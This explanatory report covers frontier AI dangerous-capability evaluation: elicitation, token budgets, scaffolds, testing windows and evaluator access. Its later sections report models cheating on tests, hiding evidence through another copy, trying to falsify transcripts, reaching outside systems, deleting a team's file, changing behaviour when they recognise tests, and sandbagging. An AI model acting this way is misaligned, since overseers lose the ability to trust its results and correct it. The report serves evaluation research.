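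This is a sensible response to a saturated test. If developers had waited for proof that a model could help someone make a weapon, the proof might have come from an attack. The drawbacks are that biologists run into more refusals and that the argument for safety now depends on safeguards working, so evaluators have to test those too. One method is a control evaluation, in which they assume the model is trying to get round its safeguards and check whether it could succeed. Shlegeris compared this to a bank that expects some of its tellers to be dishonest. When Chan made his prediction, he thought the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests.

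Developers who adopt safeguards as a precaution still have to measure the next level of danger. Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that can help create novel biological weapons, and it must decide whether each new model has crossed it. If developers applied the strictest safeguards to every model, they would not need to measure so carefully, but they would block many legitimate uses.

Safeguards that refuse requests make less sense for AI research, because the users are the developer's own staff, whom the developer wants the model to help. Here Anthropic has relied more on judgement. According to Chan, Opus 4.6 scored so high on Anthropic's tests of AI research that the company could no longer use them to rule out ASL-4, the next level up. Anthropic based its decision on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level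 remote researcher at the company.

The researchers' opinion was probably better evidence than the saturated tests, since they used the model for real work and would have noticed many of its weaknesses. But outsiders can't repeat the survey, and Chan finds it understandable that people would distrust a company's poll of its own employees. For Mythos 5, Anthropic again relied mainly on its staff's experience.

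Outside evaluators have also come to rely less on their own tests. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. It based its assessment mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This is a reasonable way to use a short testing window, but it makes the outside evaluation only as reliable as the information the developer provides.

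Anthropic's current threshold for AI research concerns the pace of progress, which no test of a single model can measure. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than, say, more computing power. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, concluded from the public version of METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

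Even much better access did not settle the matter. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's investigators saw internal evidence, but they found that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version.

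## Why does it take so long to find out what a model can do?

A model's test score depends partly on how hard evaluators worked to get it. Elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, ranges from rewording a prompt to training the model further. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. When a new model comes out, evaluators may have to redo much of the work they did on the last one.

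OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with several prompts and scaffolds (software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act). OpenAI still describes the results as a lower bound on ability, since the model could do better with longer runs, further training or a different scaffold.

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed published techniques of this kind, such as giving a model tools or picking the best of several answers, and estimated how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. UK AISI's protocol gives a similar range of five to twenty times.

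Developers have since built some of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into the models. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from methods applied after a model's initial training. Evaluators now get some of the gains without effort, but newer models also improve with methods that did little for older ones.

### Prompts and repeated attempts

Rewording a prompt needs only ordinary access to the model and can take minutes, but finding out why a prompt failed takes longer. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) recommends sorting failures into "spurious" ones, which are easy to fix and don't reflect a real limit on ability, and "real" ones with no obvious fix. For example, a failure is spurious if the model finds a security flaw but submits it in the wrong format, and probably real if the model spends hours on the wrong part of the program. Someone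 who knows both the subject and the model has to read the records, fix the spurious failures and run the test again.

Repeated attempts take less skill but more money. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. An evaluator who runs only 10 attempts will usually miss the ability, and needs 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

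In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, long attempts at hacking tasks cost about $10 each on average. At that price, 149 attempts would cost about $1,500 per task, or over $100,000 for a set of 71 tasks. Five attempts per task, which is more usual, would cost about $3,600 for the whole set, but a model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time would fail all five attempts nine times out of ten.

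A 2% success rate matters more when failed attempts are easy to repeat. A hacker can simply try again, but someone growing a virus may wait weeks to find out whether a step succeeded, so they can't easily try 50 times. It therefore helps to measure both how many tasks a model ever solves and how often it solves them. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of 11 long hacking scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 28%.

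### More computing per attempt

Models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Evaluators usually cap the total number of tokens a model can read and write during a task. The cap mattered little for older models because they soon got stuck. UK AISI and Irregular found that models released around November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical tests allowed.

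UK AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, they succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further improvement takes more tokens than the last. UK AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On those figures, a doubling adds about five points, so getting from 30% to 35% would take another 50 million tokens.

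A larger study from the institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this holds outside hacking. The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. They gave the models far more tokens than usual, let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and used the same scaffold throughout. They also analysed earlier data from two hacking tests.

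| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
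| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. HealthBench is a better example of a test where more tokens don't help, since its budget rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 problems. On the 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show their limits.

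Some of the gains came from letting models try a question again. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25 percentage points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and nine when they didn't. Even the nine-point gain overstates the benefit to a user, because the researchers gave credit if any of the answers was correct, while a user without an answer key would have to pick the right one.

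A tight budget also distorts comparisons between models. UK AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon for hacking tasks from about two hours to 14. The higher figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May, according to UK AISI. For models released over the previous year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster when evaluators measured it with the larger budget.

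Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts them off first. UK AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. No model it tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, when capped at less than 30 million tokens. Evaluators who keep the cap that worked for last year's models will therefore tend to underestimate newer ones.

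More computing doesn't always help, though. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised AI agents' success on offensive security tasks but made no meaningful difference on defensive ones, where Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its rivals. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve other models through further training. When the target was a test of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder targets, extra tokens helped an agent refine its first strategy but rarely led it to a better one.

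So evaluators have to find out, for each kind of task, whether more tokens still help and whether to spend them on one long attempt or several short ones, rather than apply one large token budget to everything. McFadyen and colleagues found that several short attempts worked best on questions a model can answer without tools, and worst on tasks where it has to work step by step in a computer environment.

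### Tools and scaffolds

A language model on its own can only produce text. To test whether it can break into a network, evaluators have to let it run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. They also have to manage its memory, because a long attempt produces more text than the model can take in at once. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold replaced earlier parts of the record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Without some way to manage memory, a budget of 50 million tokens would be of little use.

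Evaluators can build a basic scaffold with only ordinary access to the model, and they can reuse parts of it. But getting the best performance from a particular model takes engineers who can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from their own software. UK AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain in its March study came from the models and how much from the scaffold. But its comparison of models using the same type of scaffold suggests that newer models make better use of long runs.

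Even a developer testing its own model has trouble with the software. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because of problems moving the test to its own systems. OpenAI's most open-ended hacking test of GPT-5.6 Sol used a scaffold that pursued many lines of investigation in parallel, in supervised campaigns that lasted several days. Sol found credible flaws in widely used software and got further with one than GPT-5.5 had, but it did not produce a complete working attack. If a mistake in the scaffold spoils a run that long, the evaluators lose days of work.

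### Refusals and further training

A model may also score badly because it refuses to answer. OpenAI gives models a 60-question test of the practical knowledge involved in making biological weapons, with a threshold of 80% based on experts' most common answers. GPT-5.4 scored 65%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score was 83.8%. If GPT-5.4 had tried to answer every question, its score would probably have been somewhere in between, since it might have got some of the extra questions wrong.

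Testing a version of the model trained without refusals removes most of this guesswork. The testing takes no special skill, but only the developer can supply such a version, and making it takes extra work. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol both in its normal form and in a version without refusals, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. An evaluator with only the public version would first have to get past the safeguards.

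Further training, or fine-tuning, is usually the most demanding method. Evaluators need examples or tasks to train on, computing power, experience training models, and either a copy of the model or a service from the developer that lets them train it. If the first attempt fails, they may have to collect better examples and start again.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this method on models whose hidden abilities they already knew, because they had trained the models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. Rewarding the models for success often worked too when the researchers had no demonstrations. However, they warned that training might be unreliable without good demonstrations, for instance if a model's abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating.

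GPT-5.6 Sol has already outperformed human experts on a set of virology questions, scoring 55.5% to their average of 22.1%. An Alignment Forum post, *when does capability elicitation bound risk*, points out that a model might do better with a strategy no person would use than by imitating people, so training it on human demonstrations could fail to show its best performance. The post also suggests that some abilities may take more examples to bring out than evaluators have. Both problems can arise even if the model isn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

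Further training can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model's abilities, because with enough examples they may teach it something new instead of revealing what it could already do. This matters less if attackers could train the model the same way, as they can when a developer publishes it for anyone to download.

### One week or four

Outside evaluators can use more of these methods when they have more time for testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) compares testing windows of one to three weeks with windows of 20 business days or more. In the shorter windows, evaluators can try basic prompts, run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. In the longer windows, they can do all of this and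 run each test enough times to get statistically reliable results.

The comparison relies on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, because nobody has run an experiment in which the same team tested the same model for one week and then for four. It also assumes a fixed number of staff, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. It therefore doesn't show whether a larger team could do the same work in a week.

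A larger team would help only up to a point, because much of the work has to happen in order. Evaluators have to find and fix one failure before they can see the next. Suppose a test takes a day to run, a day to analyse and a day to fix. In 20 business days, a team can complete six of these cycles. A team four times as large has the same number of working hours in one week, but it can complete only three cycles in that time, because each still takes a day and a half even if the team divides the analysis and fixing perfectly. If each run lasts three days, the large team completes one cycle in its week and the small team completes four in its month.

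Laboratory trials with human participants take a long time, however many staff work on them. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology, and said that further trials of this kind might change that conclusion.

Better access to the model can make up for some of the lost time. If evaluators can see the probability the model gave to each possible next token, they need fewer runs to get a precise estimate. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that time and access are fully interchangeable, because evaluators usually need more time to make use of deeper access. Longer evaluation windows also require the developer to supervise the evaluators for longer and may delay the release.

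### When to stop

No test can show that evaluators have found the best possible method, so they have to decide when to stop looking. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the number of tokens evaluators need to give a model before extra tokens stop helping it solve harder tasks. It is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high with a very small budget, because the model hardly ever succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop when estimating what an attack would cost, but a model may still solve its hardest tasks at much larger budgets.

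When a model's score stops rising, the cause may be a time limit or poor memory management rather than the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat their flat results as specific to their set-up, since a different scaffold might change them.

What counts as a serious effort also changes. The first standard scaffold for FrontierMath allowed 100,000 tokens per problem. The usual limit later rose to 1 million, and UK AISI's study used 10 million. A score from the first set-up is now a poor guide to what the same model could do. Outside developers and researchers keep improving scaffolds after a model's release, and as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford long runs. An evaluation that was thorough when it was released can be out of date a year later, even if the developer hasn't changed the model.

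### Ordinary misusers

Evaluators who use every available method may instead exaggerate the danger. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two models had solved its hardest simulated network attack in every completed run. The institute tested them with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled, and cautions that the results don't show what the models would do with the safeguards on. Most would-be attackers have only the public version, and many couldn't build a good scaffold or tell whether the model's advice was right.

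For this reason, UK AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A test with simple prompts and a small budget better indicates what a novice could do today than one with 50 million tokens and expert engineers. Low scores from the simpler test are useful as long as nobody presents them as the model's limit.

In hacking, though, money is a minor obstacle, because an attack that costs $10 per attempt and works 2% of the time costs about $500 per success. Skill and safeguards are more serious obstacles, but a skilled person can share a scaffold with people who couldn't have built it. It makes sense for release decisions to give more weight to the higher estimate, because the model may stay in use for a long time while scaffolds improve and costs fall.

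Maximal elicitation is also realistic when the developer is the user. Its researchers have the best scaffolds, large computing budgets and sometimes versions of the model that don't refuse requests, so a test with a small budget would underestimate how much the model could speed up their work. When possible users differ this much, a range of results is more informative than a single score. OpenAI did some of this for GPT-5.6 by publishing results at several levels of reasoning effort.

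## What happens when a model recognises or games its test?

Even a test with plenty of time and good elicitation can give the wrong result because of how the model behaves during it. The model may cheat, reaching a high score by a route the task was meant to rule out. It may recognise the test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Or it may sandbag, deliberately doing worse than it can. People often call all three "gaming", but cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, behaving better during the test can make it look safer, and sandbagging can make it look less capable.

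| Problem | Usual error | Extra work before anyone can use the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The model looks more capable than it is | Search the record of each run for shortcuts, then rescore or repeat the run |
| Better behaviour in a recognised test | The model looks safer than it is | Check whether behaviour changes when the test looks more or less like real use |
| Sandbagging | The model looks less capable than it is | Try to bring out the hidden ability, often with further training |

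Undetected cheating is the least harmful of these for a decision about dangerous capabilities, because it makes the developer too cautious. Cheating is also the easiest to find, since it usually leaves traces in the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. But it can still ruin a measurement, as METR found in June 2026.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day OpenAI released its limited preview of GPT-5.6, METR (2026) published an evaluation of the largest model, Sol, done under a confidentiality agreement. METR had access to the final model, the "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its coding software and answered a questionnaire about risk.

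METR started to measure Sol's time horizon, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol obtained information about hidden tests METR would use to check its work. In another, it found hidden code that showed the expected answer.

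METR normally marks attempts in which the model games the test as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that range is more than five years of full-time work.

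How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's results. If a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators discard those runs. With the slope implied by METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an increase from 30% to 70% would make the time horizon about eight times as long.

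None of the three rules is clearly right. Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably makes the horizon too short. Counting them all as successes gives Sol credit for work it never did. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding these attempts removes mostly tasks it would have failed and makes the horizon too long.

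METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because they depended on how well it had detected the cheating and because discarding the affected runs left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR also thought the wording of the prompts and tasks could affect how often a model cheats.

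METR still assessed the risk, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

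This conclusion was reasonable, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs from that trend, and that is when an independent measurement would be most useful. The benchmark scores help, though they came from the developer.

### How often models cheat

Sol cheated an unusual amount, but every model the institute checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The institute used a language model to search the transcripts of its hacking tests for actions outside the rules. Cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, which suggests that training methods matter more. A configuration mistake made one test impossible to solve, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

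In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) estimated how much cheating can inflate a score. He gave 22 models internet access and 23 hacking challenges from past competitions. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Much of the cheating was looking up published solutions, which the basic prompt did not forbid, so the difference is better evidence of a faulty measurement than of bad intentions.

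Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. Under the strictest prompt, which included a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, the share of attempts with cheating fell from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before. Clear rules are an easy improvement, but evaluators still have to check the transcripts.

The newest models cheat at very different rates. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file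 that another team was using.

Small differences in this ranking mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and publishes the data.

These rates are for agents working alone and may be higher in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents that rarely did so alone. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record showed it had been rejected.

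### Recognising a test and behaving differently

A low cheating rate is good news only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition of a test, does not by itself make a result wrong, because a model may write "this is probably a test" and then do what it would have done anyway. To find out whether recognition changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to compare how it acts in tests and in real use, or keep the task the same and change how much it looks like a test.

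In the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (November 2026) compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Surprisingly, all six models made worse decisions in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

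SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* describes an experiment in which researchers varied what they told models about an evaluation. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was testing changed the results substantially, in one direction when the statement was true and in the other when it was false. Changing the stated objective moved GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by 74 points.

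One plausible explanation is that a model mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence, and so ignores a warning it would heed in real work. If so, a safety test can make a model look less safe than it is. The finding depends on how similar the real decisions were to those in the tests, but the experiment with stated objectives doesn't have this weakness.

Another experiment the same month found the more worrying pattern, in which a model cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line also hinted at the objective, so this does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that the word "evaluation" alone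 has little effect.

The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task, but it is a reason to be careful with Gray Swan's figures. If Fable 5.2 cheats less when it recognises a test of behaviour, its 4.1% result could partly reflect recognition rather than honesty. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw.

Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, has found models' awareness of being tested rising over a longer period. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, recalled in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that an early model mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In later work on OpenAI's o3, some training intended to improve the model's behaviour at least doubled its evaluation awareness. The benefit of such training is therefore hard to measure, since the model may behave better partly because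 it recognises more tests.

Apollo had the same difficulty with newer models. *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness* reports that Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo also found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less than GPT-5.6 Sol but recognised tests much more, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests of Astra.

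Chinese models are catching up with US models in recognising safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Neo Research also concluded that some models adjust their behaviour when they recognise a test, but the 60% score measures only recognition and doesn't show how large the adjustment is.

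Models also mistake real use for tests. A 2025 study by Apollo and the training programme MATS found that leading models were nearly as good as people at telling tests from real use but overestimated how often they were being tested, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. This could make test results more reliable, since a model that treats all use as a test is less likely to behave differently during a real one. But evaluators can't rely on this, because later models may be better at distinguishing tests from real use.

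### Sandbagging

Direct evidence of sandbagging is thinner than evidence of cheating. Researchers have shown that models can underperform on purpose, as OpenAI did by instructing Astra to do so without being detected. Showing that a model has done this in an ordinary evaluation is much harder, because a deliberate failure can look just like a real one.

A small experiment from November shows how easily a false alarm can arise. After social media posts accused Claude of sabotaging AI research, *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent on the same tasks with different descriptions of their purpose. When the agent read that its code would help train a new model and that no person would review it, the quality of its work on one task fell by 25%. A larger rerun found a smaller, statistically inconclusive gap. On a second task, the agent found the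 same fix every time.

Evaluators usually check for sandbagging by training the model further, as in the experiments with password-protected abilities, and then repeating the test. If the score jumps, the model may have been deliberately underperforming.

### What evaluators can do about it

The most direct way to find cheating is to read the transcripts, but Kouremetis had 1,518 of them, containing about 168,000 messages. At ten seconds a message, one person would need almost 12 working weeks to read everything. Instead, he had a language model read each transcript and a separate program search for known signs of cheating. When the two disagreed, he sent the case back to the language model. A person reviewed only the cases that remained unclear.

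Even with this help, a difficult investigation is expensive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, so evaluators need records that a model can't edit.

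Asking a model about its cheating saves time but is unreliable. When UK AISI did this, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and believes no model has cheated successfully in the published results. But it warns that manual review delays reliable results and that faster model releases may leave too little time for it.

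Evaluators can instead make tests harder to recognise by replacing obviously invented names and files and making sure that tools respond as they would in a real company. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent tool responses and data can reveal a test. Removing one clue may expose another, and evaluators have to run the test again to find it. A newer model may then detect a clue that its predecessor missed.

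Developers may also reduce only the test awareness that a model puts into writing. The researcher Ivanov argued that this had happened in one evaluation, leaving unspoken awareness in place. A similar objection applies to Astra. OpenAI measures Astra's test-related reasoning by having another model read its chain of thought, but Astra writes much less than Sol. *OpenAI's Astra Alignment Claims Are Dubious* argues that Astra may therefore recognise tests without saying so. That is possible, but Astra may also write less because it is more efficient.

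Researchers can look for unspoken awareness of a test in the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Using only those numbers, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, on examples of tests and real use to distinguish between the two. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used this approach. *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness* reports that analysis of this kind showed Claude Mythos recognising tests and changing its behaviour with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

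A probe is quick to run, but building and checking one takes specialists with access to the model's internals, and they must repeat at least some of the work for each new model. A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies tests, such as a formal style of writing. A better experiment suppresses the suspected signal and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

Drawing tests from real use may be the most promising way to deal with models recognising their tests. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each and had Sol write a new one. An automated grader then counted the unsafe replies. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the estimated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

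Most of this process is automatic, so developers can repeat it for each model without writing new scenarios. But it needs many conversations, because at the forecast rate a sample of 10,000 turns would contain less than one case of harassment on average. It also can't cover uses that people invent after release. OpenAI included only text conversations from users who had allowed it to use their data. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

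Outside evaluators don't normally have access to millions of private conversations. OpenAI tried a public substitute, taking about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset and generating new replies with five OpenAI models. People now use AI differently, so these older conversations may miss some current failures. Testing agents is harder because a simulation has to imitate the tools and files they work with as well as the conversation.

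Another option is to study how models behave in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and of falsely reporting success in about 2%. Test recognition is much less of a concern with such data, but the data for a new model exist only after people have started to use it.

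### When visible misbehaviour is reassuring

Sol cheated and also concealed misbehaviour. In one incident OpenAI reported, it tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared this, because if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably also detect more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

METR credited OpenAI for not training Sol to make its chain of thought look better, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. It also credited the company for monitoring Sol extensively during internal use and for telling METR about the incidents it found.

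The argument has an obvious weakness, because the faults a developer catches are poor evidence of how many it misses. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and a model that hid its behaviour well would have produced fewer detected incidents. METR said it could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

Astra's much lower cheating rate has two possible explanations. OpenAI may have trained the model to behave better, or the model may have become better at recognising tests and avoiding detection. The first more likely explains most of such a large drop, because OpenAI changed its training to achieve it and Astra improved on several different tests. But Astra can underperform without being detected when instructed to, which makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

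Evaluators could learn more by planting known misbehaviour and measuring how much of it the developer's monitors catch, but they would need to work with the monitoring system to do this. METR says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

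## What can outside evaluators see, and what are they allowed to say?

Outside evaluators can study only what a developer lets them see, and they often need its permission to publish their findings. A longer testing window changes neither restriction. More weeks with Sol, for example, would not have let METR check monitoring systems it had no access to.

### Levels of access

Researchers usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send the model text and read its replies. Grey-box access gives them a partial view of how the model works, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next token. White-box access includes the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the activations, which are the numbers it computes as it works. Authors draw the boundaries differently. Charnock and colleagues class a model's raw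 chain of thought as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes it as grey-box.

The simplest kind of access is an interface like the one customers use, usually with a cap on how much evaluators can send. It lets them test whether a jailbreak works on the finished product, which outsiders otherwise can't do before release.

A version without refusals lets evaluators test what the model could do if its safeguards failed. With only the public version, they often can't tell whether the model failed a task or refused it, which made GPT-5.4's score on the biological weapons test hard to interpret.

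The raw chain of thought helps explain why a model behaved as it did. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so its scores gave no sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples from this test, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. It may have answered honestly because it suspected a test.

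Training the model further lets evaluators find out what it could do if someone else trained it. That person could be a customer, if the developer sells fine-tuning, or a thief who has stolen the weights.

Evaluators need access to a model's activations to find out whether it recognises tests when its output doesn't show this. This access also helps them look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors are very hard to find through black-box testing, even with all the training data.

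Internal documents can reveal things about a company that testing its model can't, such as whether managers overrode a failed test or whether staff already use a stronger model. Access to documents can also lead to better tests. OpenAI let outside reviewers read its methods and test results for gpt-oss, a model it published for anyone to download, and changed its fine-tuning procedure after hearing their advice.

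### What evaluators received

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the access that developers gave outside evaluators, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers.

| Model | Deepest access reported | Cap on queries | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Version without refusals | Not stated | Needs approval for pre-release tests, but not for tests of the released model |
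| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshot | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary model with safety filters off | Higher than for customers | Google's staff wrote the reports |
| Grok 4 | Version without refusals | Higher than for customers | After company review and possible redaction |
| GLM-4.6 | Version without refusals | None | Free after release |

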